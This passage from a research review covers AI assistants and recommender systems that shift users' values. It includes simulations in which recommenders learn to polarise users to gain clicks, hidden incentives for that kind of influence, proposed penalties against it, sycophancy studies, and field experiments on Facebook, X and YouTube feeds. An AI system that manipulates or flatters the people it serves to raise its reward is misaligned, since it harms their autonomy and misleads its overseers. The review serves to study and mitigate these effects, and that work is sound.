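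The other main risk the paper describes is that distinct groups lose the values that suit their own circumstances and converge on the average. In the basic model, people's influence on each other causes this convergence. The derivation assumes an unchanging environment, so the assistants catch up with their users and no longer affect the result. Unequal social networks make the assistants' effect larger. If outdated assistants hold back 10% of the people in a random network, the population's ability to keep up falls by about 10%, but it falls much more if those people are the best connected.

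Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, present a model in which lock-in can be permanent. A group of people and one AI adviser try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person makes private measurements and also treats the adviser's opinion as independent evidence, without realising that the adviser formed it partly from what they had told it. They therefore count their own opinions twice, and the adviser passes the inflated confidence on to everyone else. The outcome depends on the number of people multiplied by the adviser's trust in them and by their trust in the adviser. The group converges on the truth if this product is 1 or less, but never does if it is greater, because confidence then grows faster than new evidence comes in. With 100 people, trust of just over 0.1 in each direction is enough to prevent convergence. In the DeepMind model, by contrast, experience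 always counts for the same fixed amount, so it eventually prevails.

Qiu and colleagues' evidence from real conversations is mixed. In a public collection of ChatGPT logs, the moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages became less varied over the year among GPT-4 users but more varied among GPT-3.5 users. Variety also turned downward when new versions of the models replaced old ones, which they regard as early evidence of a feedback loop. But a fall in variety would not show that users had moved toward the model's own position.

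### What the model can show

The second of the four questions is whether people moved toward the system's position. The assistant in the basic model has no position of its own, but it pulls users toward its picture of them, which consists entirely of values they used to hold. It differs from a chatbot with opinions, and also from the therapy chatbot in the earlier example, whose target stays fixed at Charlie's initial preferences.

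One extension does give the assistant values of its own. Its model of the user now moves partly toward the user and partly toward a fixed position *C*, chosen by the developer, at a rate *c*:

dM/dt = λ(V − M) + c(C − M).

Suppose that the environment stays at 1, the developer's values are at 0, and both λ and *c* are 0.1. Solving the equations for the point at which everything stops moving gives:

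| Pull (α) | User | Assistant | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

In this extension, a stronger pull permanently improves agreement by moving people toward the developer's values. The assistant also ends up further from the environment, because it follows users it has already influenced. The paper discusses the extension as a way distinct groups could lose their differences, but does not state the consequence for agreement.

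Other models also give the AI system a position of its own. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) applies similar equations to writing style. Writers who fully conform to a language model with a fixed style end up writing exactly like it, so the difference between them disappears although only the writers have changed. If each writer has a personalised model that learns from them, the writers can keep distinct styles. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, an AI system that edits people's posts draws opinions toward a point it treats as neutral. That paper also measured the slant that nine language models introduced when they rewrote posts. One of them, for example, shifted posts in favour of feminism even when instructed to preserve their meaning.

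The DeepMind paper does not estimate its pull from data. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports shifts in moral judgment that lasted 14 days, but we can't infer from such shifts how strongly an assistant draws people back toward their old values. A single number for the pull is also a strong simplification. Kanwal and Tran distinguish immediate wants, practical goals, identity and abstract values, and an assistant might affect some of these much more than others.

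The finding that any pull does harm depends on the assumption that the assistant learns about the environment only from the user, and always with a delay. A real assistant might tell someone about a change before they noticed it. The paper considers only the opposite possibility, in which the assistant filters what its user learns about the world. In the steady-drift example with a pull of 0.1, if the assistant replaces half of the environment's signal with its own model of the user, the user's distance from the environment rises from 0.08 to 0.18, while the gap between user and assistant stays at 0.02.

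Finally, the model treats whatever the environment favours as correct. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption fails when society changes for the worse, for example when human rights protections erode. An assistant that held its users to their earlier values would then be protecting them, and the distance of 0.24 would be a benefit, even though the equations would be the same.

### Assistants that adapt faster

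The simplest remedy in the paper is for assistants to update their models of users more quickly. In the steady-drift example with a pull of 0.5, when λ rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the user's distance from the environment falls from 0.24 to 0.08, and the gap between user and assistant falls from 0.02 to 0.004. Agreement improves here because the assistant learns, as its designers would want. Faster learning cannot bring the user's distance below 0.04, the distance with no pull.

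A more ambitious proposal is to weaken the pull whenever the user's values are far from the environment and let it return once the user has caught up. In a simulated shock, this frees users who would otherwise stay near their old values. But if the assistant still learns slowly, its model stays near the old values and draws the user back when the pull returns, so Tomašev and colleagues propose also raising the learning rate. Both adjustments depend on the distance between the user's values and the environment, which an assistant cannot observe directly. They say developers would have to approximate it with other signals. Where people disagree about which values suit current conditions, whoever chose those signals would also be deciding when a user needed to change.

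The authors warn that rapid updating could make the system oscillate. Closer tracking may also encourage sycophancy, which is a separate setting in the model. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, gave 14 language models messages designed to invite agreement and counted how often the models endorsed something that called for correction or qualification. Placing a matching profile of the user directly before the message raised this rate by 6.97 percentage points. The effect varies between models. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that memory profiles increased agreement in Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 but made no significant difference in GPT 5.1. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' tests, even a conversation with a different person made inappropriate agreement more common, so a better model of the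 user is not its only cause.

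## Recommender systems in simulation: the incentive and a penalty for it

In the DeepMind model, researchers set the strength of the assistant's pull by hand. A recommender system, which chooses the posts, videos or products a user sees, can instead learn to influence people if its training rewards the result. Between 2020 and 2022, several groups built simulations to find out when this happens, and others have since retested and extended them. Researchers know a simulated user's preferences exactly and can run the same user with a different recommender, so they can tell what each recommender caused. But they have to decide beforehand how users change, and only experiments on real feeds can show whether people change the same way.

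A recommender's usual score measures how well the items it shows match what users want at the time, so the score rises when users come to want things that are easier to supply.

### Why a longer horizon makes influence pay

A myopic recommender counts only the next click, while one with a longer horizon adds up the clicks it expects over many steps. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023; first released in 2021) simulates a user who clicks on 40% of the left-wing articles she sees and 10% of the centrist and right-wing ones. The system will show her 30 articles. Each right-wing article makes her more likely to click on left-wing ones. Suppose, for illustration, that each one raises that probability by a tenth, so the first raises it from 40% to 44%.

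A myopic recommender always shows her left-wing articles, because she has a 40% chance of clicking on one and only a 10% chance of clicking on a right-wing article. Its expected total is 12 clicks. Opening with one right-wing article loses 0.3 expected clicks but adds 0.04 to each of the next 29 recommendations, or 1.16 in total, which makes up the loss within eight steps. Opening with seven right-wing articles raises her chance of clicking on a left-wing article to 75%, the highest the simulation allows, and raises the expected total to about 18. A recommender that counts clicks over all 30 steps therefore does better if it polarises her before showing her the left-wing articles she likes.

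Polarisation is only one way to make users more rewarding. Carroll and colleagues, who proposed a penalty for such influence in a 2022 paper, note that a platform may have more content for some tastes than others, and that people with strong tastes may engage more than people with mild ones. Users who choose less randomly are also easier to serve.

### A recommender that learned to polarise

Kasirzadeh and Evans call this kind of influence "user tampering" and define it with a causal diagram, in which arrows run from each variable to the ones it affects. Their diagram includes the user's interests, which the recommender cannot observe. Two students may click on the same three articles about student politics, one because she cares about politics and the other because his friends are in the photos. The system has identical records of them, but she is more likely to click on an article about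 federal politics next. With hidden interests included, the diagram contains this path:

recommendation → user's interests → later clicks → reward.

Tampering is "learnable" if the recommender can affect users' interests and doing so would increase its expected reward. A recommender "exploits" tampering if, in at least one situation, it makes a different recommendation than it would have made after the same training in a world where recommendations didn't affect interests. Tampering can therefore be learnable in a task even if a particular recommender never exploits it.

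To test for exploitation, Kasirzadeh and Evans trained the recommender with Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-run reward of each available choice. The recommender chose 30 times between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. There were five kinds of user: the strongly left-wing one described above, a moderate one who clicked on 30% of left-wing and 25% of centrist articles, their right-wing mirror images, and a centrist. Articles from the opposing side made left-wing and right-wing users more interested in their own side's articles, in line with studies of social media that found exposure to opposing views can polarise people.

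The researchers then observed the trained recommender over 10,000 runs with each user. With left-wing users, it recommended centrist and left-wing articles for roughly the first quarter of a run, which revealed the user's type. In the second quarter it mainly recommended right-wing articles, despite their low click rate, and in the second half it went back to left-wing ones. It did the reverse with right-wing users. With the centrist user, whose interests it could not change in the simulation, it kept close to the user's initial preferences. The same three phases appeared with four kinds of user that were not in its training.

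This pattern is good evidence of exploitation, because a recommender that has already identified a user as left-wing would otherwise have no reason to show her right-wing articles. How much the strategy gained is less clear, because a crude baseline earned similar rewards by recommending at random for the first ten steps and then keeping to the source with the best record. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, since training kept producing the polarising strategy although another one did about as well. But ten random recommendations include more than three from the opposing side on average, so the baseline accidentally polarised its users too.

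The experiment also made tampering easy to find. It had only three sources, and the researchers chose a simple form of Q-learning because, unlike the versions commercial systems rely on, it provably approaches the best strategy. The result shows that polarising users increased the system's reward in this environment, but not that a large platform's system would discover something similar. The researchers also use "preferences", "opinions" and "beliefs" interchangeably for what the simulation represented as the probability of a click.

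### Why a short horizon is not a complete remedy

If a long horizon creates the incentive, a company could train its recommender to count only the next click. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) had already shown how this can fail. The paper defines auto-induced distributional shift as any change that an algorithm causes in its own future data, such as a change in its users. An incentive to cause such a shift is present if the shift would improve performance. It is revealed if the algorithm would learn to act on it, given enough capacity and training, and hidden otherwise. Such myopic training leaves the incentive present but is supposed to keep it hidden.

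They devised two simple tests of whether it does. In one, the learner predicts two random numbers, each with an average of 0, so the best prediction for both is 0. But predicting more than 0.5 for one removes all randomness from the other at the next step. A learner that does this accepts at least 0.25 of extra squared error now in return for an easier task later.

The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that the learner plays against its own past self. Its reward depends on its current choice and its previous one:

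| Previous choice | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always increases the immediate reward by 0.5 and reduces the next step's reward by 1. A learner that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −0.5. A myopic learner should still defect. If it cooperates, that is equivalent to giving up a click now to have an easier user later.

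Standard training methods passed both tests almost every time. Failures became common when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which trains many learners and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Each learner still optimized only its current reward. But a learner that has been cooperating for some time earns 0 per step, while one that has been defecting earns −0.5, so the copying tends to favour cooperators. Large populations and frequent comparisons made failure more likely. The hypothetical company that released whichever of ten assistants had the smallest gap with its users would create the same kind of reward. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) raises a similar possibility for real recommenders, where repeated retraining and tuning on short-term measures might favour manipulative strategies that raise long-term profits.

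Even without this selection, myopic Q-learning cooperated most of the time in 10 of 30 runs. The learner usually repeated its last action, so it mostly saw cooperation follow cooperation, with a reward of 0, and defection follow defection, with a reward of −0.5. This made cooperation look better than it was. The failure occurred only when the researchers gave the learner a particular starting state and an artificial first memory, so it may be rare in practice.

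Krueger and colleagues' remedy, "context swapping", rotates learners among copies of the environment. If a learner gives up immediate reward, the later benefit goes to whichever learner arrives next. This reduced cooperation to nearly its normal level in the simple tests, although cooperation still reached 20% in one setting with ten learners.

Context swapping did not work in Krueger and colleagues' simulation of a news recommender, which had ten types of user and ten types of article. Users became more interested in any topic the system showed them, and more likely to come back if they liked it. Population-based training made the recommenders accurate sooner, but users' interests also changed faster and further. The extra change appeared only among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that weaker ones could not exploit the incentive. After a few hundred steps, the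 audience typically consisted of a single type of user, an extreme case of a score that improves because of who stays. Krueger and colleagues believe that context swapping doesn't suit this setting because the copies of the environment become different over time, so the best behaviour in one may not be the best in another.

### Removing the incentive leaves some influence

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) reran the news simulation from 100 random starting points in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They tested a different remedy, which was to score each recommender as if users' preferences had developed independently of its recommendations.

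They explain the idea with a robot whose task is to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person is blocking the short path, and the robot could push them into the river. If the robot's score assumes that the person stays on the path, pushing them doesn't raise the score. If the person falls in for some other reason, the robot will still take the short path. The robot therefore has no incentive to move the person or to keep them where they are.

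For the recommender, Farquhar and colleagues tried three assumptions about how users' preferences would otherwise develop. They held preferences at their starting point, simulated them under a random recommender, or let each user's preference for their favourite topic grow slightly stronger at every step. Using any of the three reduced the change in preferences by a similar amount, without a meaningful loss of accuracy. Context swapping slowed the change at first but led to more change in the end.

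Some change in users' interests remained under every method. Even a recommender that chose at random caused some, because users in this simulation become more interested in whatever they see. An accurate recommender keeps showing people the same topics, which strengthens their interest whether or not the system has an incentive to do so. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that removing the incentive is enough only if a system's unintended effects are harmless.

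### How the penalty works

Carroll and colleagues (2022) start from the same difficulty and propose penalising the influence itself. Before releasing a recommender, designers would predict how it will change users' preferences and count some of those changes against it.

In their simulation, each preference is a direction on a circle, and so is each item. The match between an item and a preference is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 at a right angle and −1 if they are opposite. Users start at around 130°. At every step the recommender shows a mixture of items, and the user picks one with a probability proportional to

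(item's share of the mixture) × exp(β × match).

The number β determines how consistently users pick what they like. It varies with their position on the circle, with peaks of 1 at 80° and 4 at 270°. If a feed contains all directions equally, the average match between what users pick and what they like is about 0.45 at 80° and 0.86 at 270°. A recommender can therefore almost double its score with the same feed by moving users from 80° to 270°, although nothing in the simulation makes them better off there.

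The simulated users also change their preferences, in line with an economic theory of how people choose what to like. They tend to drift toward preferences they expect the feed to satisfy, and they expect future feeds to contain more of whatever is common in the current one. A recommender can therefore move their preferences around the circle by changing what is common in the feed.

A real platform cannot observe preferences, so Carroll and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate them. They trained it on simulated ten-step histories of the items shown and the items chosen, the only data a platform would have. The network estimates a user's preferences at the next step, and the choice rule converts this estimate into a prediction of what the user will pick. Training improves the estimates by making the predictions fit the actual choices. To forecast the effect of a new recommender,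 the researchers have it produce a feed. They then simulate the user's choice, add the feed and the choice to the history, and repeat. They can also estimate a user's initial preferences from later behaviour and simulate how that user's preferences would have changed with another recommender.

To decide which changes to penalise, Carroll and colleagues define "safe shifts", or changes in preferences that designers are willing to trust. The simplest safe shift is no change, which makes the initial preferences the baseline. They also use "natural preference shifts", which are ideally the changes a user would undergo with access to all content and full control over their own development. Nobody can observe such a user, so Carroll and colleagues substitute the preferences the user would form with a random recommender.

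For each baseline, they add up a difference over all the items the user chooses:

D = sum of (match with current preferences − match with baseline preferences).

The penalised objective subtracts a multiple of D for each baseline from the total match with current preferences. If both multiples are 1/3, it becomes

current − ⅓(current − initial) − ⅓(current − random) = ⅓(current + initial + random),

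where each word stands for the total match with those preferences. The penalised recommender is therefore looking for items that suit the user's present preferences, their initial ones and the ones a random feed would have produced, all with equal weight. This is the weighting in the experiments.

The penalty applies when a recommender serves a user's new preferences better than the baseline ones. D does not measure how far the user has moved. If a user moves from 130° to 150° and picks an item at 140°, the item matches the old and new preferences equally well, so D is 0.

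### The baseline reverses the ranking

Carroll and colleagues trained myopic and long-horizon recommenders with and without the penalty. The table gives the total match, averaged over 1,000 simulated runs. A perfect match over ten steps, the length of the histories in the training data, would score 10.

| Preferences used for scoring | Myopic | Long-horizon | Myopic, penalised | Long-horizon, penalised |
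|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Formed under a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

The unpenalised long-horizon recommender is the best of the four when judged by users' current preferences and the worst when judged by their initial preferences. The reverse is true of the penalised one. The random-feed baseline gives the same order as the initial preferences. A company that measured only how well its feed matched users' current preferences would therefore choose the recommender that does worst by the other two measures.

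The scores are negative because unpenalised long-horizon training drew users toward 270°, which is 140° from where they typically started. An item at 270° perfectly matches a user whose preference has moved there, but its match with the typical starting preference of 130° is −0.77. With a random feed, users tended to drift the other way, toward 80°. This is almost opposite 270°, so the score against this baseline is even lower. The myopic recommender also pushed users toward 270°, though less strongly, which supports Carroll and colleagues' view that a short horizon is not enough to prevent this.

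The penalised long-horizon recommender scores 6.21 by users' initial preferences and 5.28 by their current ones. Like the outdated assistants in the DeepMind model, it serves users' past preferences better than their current ones. The 5.28 is about 30% below the unpenalised long-horizon score and 8% below the myopic one, though Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight.

The researchers regard the sum of the three scores as a better guide to value than any one of them, and the penalised long-horizon recommender has by far the highest sum. But its training maximised that sum, so the high total shows that the training worked and is only weak evidence that users were better off. The penalised myopic recommender improved on the unpenalised one on all three scores, but the researchers call its behaviour somewhat arbitrary because it optimised the new objective only one step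 at a time.

These figures come from recommenders trained and scored with exact knowledge of the simulated users. The penalty still helped when Carroll and colleagues instead trained the long-horizon recommenders on users simulated by their neural network. The exact sums were 15.52 with the penalty and 3.36 without it.

The network was less reliable as a warning system, because it greatly understated the problem with the recommender that most needed attention. It estimated that the unpenalised recommender in the table scored 2.05 against the random-feed baseline, when the true score was −1.09. It still ranked the penalised recommender higher.

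### Objections to the penalty, and the replies

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they built the environment so that a long-horizon recommender would act on its incentive, and that real settings may not have this property. They wanted to test whether their method could detect and reduce harmful influence, so the simulation had to contain some. Krueger and colleagues also stress that they designed their news simulation so that users' interests change. Neither study can therefore show how common the problem is on real platforms.

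The method also depends on knowing the rule by which users choose. If someone starts clicking on more sport, they may like it more or may just be choosing less randomly, and the network can't tell which without the rule. Carroll and colleagues reply that some assumption of this kind is almost unavoidable, and that earlier studies made a far stronger one by assuming the entire process by which preferences change. When they supplied a moderately wrong rule, the estimates remained close to the best possible ones. Larger errors in the rule made the estimates worse, but they also made the network worse at predicting choices, which a real platform could check. Even a network that predicts choices well could still estimate preferences wrongly, because different preferences can lead to the same choices.

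A random feed is a doubtful substitute for having no recommender, because people still react to random items. Farquhar and colleagues found that a random recommender changed users in the news simulation, and in Carroll and colleagues' own simulation, users shown random items drift from 130° toward 80°. On a real platform, random items would also reflect whatever people upload most. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, find the idea of penalising the wrong kind of shift promising but write that "the execution is lacking". Kanwal and Tran, who propose limits on how far a system may shift preferences, say that the appropriate baseline depends on cultural and developmental context. Carroll and colleagues defend the random feed as an approximation that at least removes the recommender's control over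 what people see. They combine it with the initial preferences to avoid relying on a single definition of a safe shift.

Neither baseline distinguishes welcome changes from unwelcome ones. One of the *meta-preferences* paper's two authors dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them. If a recommender gradually introduced him to mushroom recipes until he enjoyed them, they would score badly by his initial preferences, and perhaps also by the preferences he would have formed with a random feed that rarely included mushrooms. Ashton and Franklin argue that a system can recognise the change as welcome only by learning his meta-preferences, meaning his preferences about his own preferences. They admit that a recommender might then try to change the meta-preferences too. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* adds that platforms have a conflict of interest here, for instance when users would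 like to spend less time on them.

Carroll and colleagues accept that their penalty will flag some harmless changes. They intend it to be cautious but don't want a system that actively keeps preferences static. They treat a large departure from the safe shifts as a reason to investigate, not as proof of harm. This reasoning works better for testing than for training. When designers use the penalty to check a recommender before release, a false alarm leads to an unnecessary review. But if they train on it, the recommender learns to avoid the harmless change, and nobody finds out that users would have welcomed it.

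Krueger and colleagues distinguish a system with no incentive to change people's preferences from one with an incentive to preserve them. They often prefer the former because it leaves room for people to change through good arguments or evidence. Farquhar and colleagues' method removes the incentive to change preferences but allows accidental influence. The penalty also limits accidental influence, but it gives the recommender an incentive to keep serving old preferences. Carroll and colleagues (2024) find a similar trade-off among eight possible objectives, all of which can either permit undesirable influence or be impractically cautious.

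### Later simulations

Some later work avoids the choice of baseline by specifying the harm directly. Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024), in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, looked for recommenders that balance clicks against users' tendency to consume harmful content as their interests change. In a simulation that started from real film data, their methods did better on clicks and harm combined than the alternatives they tested. This approach requires someone to decide in advance which content is harmful, which is much harder for political views than for videos that encourage self-harm.

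*Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) treats recommendations as predictions that change the preferences they are meant to predict. It distinguishes this feedback from ordinary bias in recommendations, which can arise even when preferences stay fixed. Biased recommendations in a simulation therefore do not prove that users' preferences changed.

Researchers have also begun to replace hand-written rules for simulated users with language models. In *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026), each simulated user has a profile of its preferences, a short-term memory of recent interactions and a complete history. The language model periodically reviews the history and revises the profile, while keeping the preferences the user had before the simulation began. Researchers therefore don't have to write an equation for how tastes change, but the results depend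 on whether the model revises the profile the way a real person's tastes would change.

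## Experiments on real social media and video feeds

Field experiments test whether real people change as the simulated users did, usually by randomly assigning some users a different feed and comparing them with users who keep their usual one. Most of these trials measure political attitudes, such as views on gun control or feelings about the opposing party. A recommender's score depends instead on which posts and videos people want to see, so the trials offer only indirect evidence on whether a recommender can raise its score by influencing users.

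### Three months with a different feed

Some of the largest trials ran on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US presidential election. Academics designed them with Meta, which could not block publication. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial with 23,377 American Facebook users. From 24 September to 23 December, Facebook ranked all content from friends, Pages and groups that shared the user's political leaning lower in the feeds of about half of them. Such content made up 36.2% of what these users saw, compared with 53.7% in the control group.

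The change had no measurable effect on any of eight attitude measures, including ideological extremity, belief in false claims and hostility toward the other party (affective polarization). Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero (a standard deviation is a common measure of how much people differ from one another). The researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on all eight. None of their 272 estimates for particular groups, such as people with strong views or little political knowledge, was statistically significant.

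Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, replaced the ranking algorithms of Facebook and Instagram for some users with a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first. Over three months, people with this feed saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms, and less uncivil content on Facebook. Their political knowledge and polarization, both on issues and toward the other party, did not change significantly.

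Both trials took something away from people who already used the platforms. For ethical reasons, Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded content rather than increasing it, and they warn that an increase might have a larger effect.

### Adding slanted or hostile content

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, increased the share of like-minded recommendations on a website they built to look like YouTube, using real videos and recommendations about gun control or the minimum wage. Across four experiments, they recruited 8,883 Americans, who watched for an average of 23 minutes. In three of the experiments, participants began with one video and then chose up to four more, each from a menu of four. A balanced menu offered two videos from each side, while a slanted menu offered three from the same side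 as the video they had just watched and one from the other. These participants gave their views about a week beforehand and again straight after watching.

The researchers scored policy views from 0, the most liberal, to 1, the most conservative. In most groups the slanted menu had no detectable effect on these views, although each of the three experiments was large enough to reliably detect a shift of 0.02 to 0.04. Both exceptions came from one minimum-wage experiment. Compared with people who had balanced menus, conservatives ended up 0.03 more conservative, and moderates who had started with a conservative video ended up 0.05 more conservative. A difference of 0.05 would result if one person in five moved one step on every five-point question.

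The slanted menu had a larger effect on what people watched. It raised the liberal share of the videos liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowered the liberal share of those conservatives chose by 12. But people picking videos at random would also have shifted by about 12 points, because the menu contained more from one side. A platform that inferred preferences from viewing might conclude that its users had become more partisan when only the menu had changed.

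The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole" theory that recommendations radicalise people by becoming more and more extreme. Its 1,032 participants watched a fixed series of minimum-wage videos that either became more extreme or stayed at the same level. The escalation made no detectable difference to their views. Moderates' views did differ depending on whether they watched a liberal or a conservative series, so the survey could detect persuasion. Liu and colleagues also examined YouTube's actual recommendations on these topics and found that the videos recommended after extreme ones were slightly more moderate.

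Changing how many hostile political posts people saw on X for a week changed how they felt about the other party. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,256 Democrats and Republicans during the 2024 election campaign. Participants installed a browser extension that rearranged their feeds as they opened them. A language model scored every political post for eight features, including hostility toward the other party and support for undemocratic practices, and posts with at least four counted as hostile. Participants saw their ordinary feeds for three days. For the next seven days, one group had hostile posts moved down and another had extra hostile posts added, each with its own control group.

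Participants rated their feelings toward the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Moving hostile posts down made people 2.11 degrees warmer than the control group, and adding them made people 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each effect to about three years of change in American partisan hostility. But the 95% confidence intervals run from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the warming and from 0.17 to 4.79 for the cooling, so the true effects could be very small. The changes in anger and sadness that people reported while scrolling did not show up in a survey the day after the trial ended. Because that survey came so soon, it didn't measure how long the change in warmth lasted.

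*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025) found a similar immediate reaction to posts that Twitter's own algorithm selected. After reading them, users felt worse about their political opponents and better about their own side than after reading posts from a chronological feed. The paper does not establish whether such reactions have lasting effects.

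### When switching the algorithm off comes too late

The University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026) describes a longer experiment, published in *Nature*, in which Germain Gauthier, Roland Hodler, Philine Widmer and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya tested X's own algorithm. They randomly assigned about 5,000 active American users to the algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks and surveyed them before and after.

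Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved users' opinions to the right. They became more likely to prioritize Republican policy issues, to consider the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and to express pro-Kremlin views on Ukraine. The university's account gives the direction of these shifts but not their size. Switching the algorithm off had no effect on political attitudes, and the researchers found no effect on which party people said they supported.

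They attribute the asymmetry to the accounts that people followed. The algorithm promoted posts by right-wing activists, and users with the algorithmic feed began to follow those activists. They kept following them after the algorithm was turned off. Because a chronological feed consists of posts from followed accounts, it still showed them some of the content that the algorithm had introduced.

Of these field trials, this one comes closest to showing people moving toward what a recommender served. Users' opinions moved in the same political direction as the posts it promoted, and they chose to see more from the same sources. Following an account is also more like what a recommender tries to predict than holding an opinion on Ukraine. However, some users may have followed accounts only because they discovered who wrote the kind of post they already liked.

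The asymmetry also makes the 2020 results harder to interpret. Guess and colleagues moved people out of algorithmic feeds, the direction that had no effect on X. If Facebook's algorithm had already influenced its users, switching it off in the autumn of 2020 may have come too late to reverse that. Nyhan and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot capture the effects of earlier use, and they call for experiments on new users. They found no sign that their results depended on how long someone had been on Facebook, which counts against an effect that builds steadily over many years. But the shift on X took no more than seven weeks. If people adapt that quickly, nearly everyone in the 2020 trials would have done so long before the trials began. The results are equally compatible with Facebook's algorithm never having had such an effect.

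### Why a week can matter more than three months

Showing people fewer hostile posts on X for a week changed their feelings, but showing people fewer like-minded posts on Facebook for three months did not. What the researchers changed probably matters more than how long the trials lasted. The Facebook trial demoted posts based on who shared them, regardless of content, so uncivil content fell only from 3.15% to 2.81% of what people saw. On X, hostile posts made up 10.6% of participants' feeds before the intervention, and moving them down cut exposure to them by 91%.

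Politics also took up far more of the feed on X than on Facebook. About 32% of the posts that participants viewed on X dealt with politics or social issues, partly because Piccardi and colleagues had screened out people who saw hardly any such posts. For the median American Facebook user, the share of political content was 6.9%.

Liu and colleagues ran the shortest experiments, and they say that months or years of slanted recommendations might have effects that 23 minutes did not. But they also reviewed a decade of experiments in the journal *PNAS* that showed people videos, texts or images. The median exposure was 101 seconds, and many of the studies reported strong effects. A simpler explanation is that the slanted menu barely changed what people saw. Over four choices, a shift of 12 percentage points amounts to about half a video per person.

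Political attitudes may also be unusually hard to move. Kanwal and Tran review research on how making a choice can change people's preferences, and report that this happens most often when the initial preference is weak or uncertain. Americans' feelings about the two main parties in an election year are often strong and certain. The results from X fit this pattern, because opinions on current issues moved while party allegiance did not. Tastes in cooking videos or music may be much easier to change, but none of these trials measured them.

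All of these trials compare groups of users on the same platform, so they could also miss effects that the algorithm has on both groups. If an algorithm rewards angry posts, people may write more of them, and users who switch to a chronological feed will see some of those posts too. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* raises this as a limit of Guess and colleagues' trial.

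### Whether influence paid off for the platform

For a recommender trained on clicks or viewing time, influence is worth something only if it produces more of them. Four of the trials measured both attitudes and use of the platform:

| Experiment | Effect on attitudes | Effect on use |
|---|---|---|
| Nyhan and colleagues: fewer like-minded posts | None measurable | No significant change in time spent |
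| Guess and colleagues: chronological feed | None significant | Large drop in time spent and activity |
| Liu and colleagues: slanted menus | None detectable in most groups | 7.3 minutes more in one group of moderates, 4.9 minutes less in another |
| Piccardi and colleagues: hostile posts moved down or added | 2.11 degrees warmer or 2.48 degrees colder | No significant change in visits, time, reposts or likes |

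None of the four experiments shows both a clear change in attitudes and a clear gain for the platform. Guess and colleagues' trial confirms that ranking algorithms keep people on Facebook and Instagram for longer. Attitudes stayed the same when the algorithms were removed, so the most likely reason is that the algorithms are good at finding what people already want to see. However, a taste that the algorithms had created earlier would produce the same results.

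The differences in viewing time on the copy of YouTube could also have arisen without any change in preferences. The 7.3 extra minutes came from moderates who started with a liberal video, and the 4.9 lost minutes from those who started with a conservative one. Liu and colleagues point out that their sample leaned liberal, so even its moderates were somewhat liberal. A menu with more conservative videos may have put them off.

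Piccardi and colleagues' results leave more room for a gain in engagement. People who had extra hostile posts added to their feeds reposted 1.07% of what they saw, compared with 0.52% in the control group. Those who saw fewer hostile posts reposted 0.46%, compared with 0.74% in their control group. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the researchers expect any true effect to be small. But a company that tests its algorithms on millions of users can detect and select for differences much too small to show up in a study of 1,256 people. Hostile posts did not attract more engagement than other political posts, though political posts as a whole attracted more than nonpolitical ones.

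Engagement can rise without any change in people's preferences. To test whether preferences changed, researchers could end a trial by giving the algorithmic-feed group and the control group the same menu. If the algorithmic-feed group chose more of what their feed used to show them than the control group did, their preferences would have moved toward what the recommender served. Researchers could also keep a copy of the recommender from before the trial. If that copy predicted the algorithmic-feed group's clicks on the shared menu better than it predicted the control group's, the shift would have made the algorithmic-feed group easier to serve.

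Nyhan and colleagues report a partial measure of this kind. People who saw fewer like-minded posts became more likely to comment on or share the ones they did see, by 0.13 standard deviations. Three months of seeing less from their own side had apparently not weakened their taste for it. But the two groups saw different sets of posts, and the like-minded posts that stayed near the top of the altered feed may have been the ones the algorithm predicted would appeal most.

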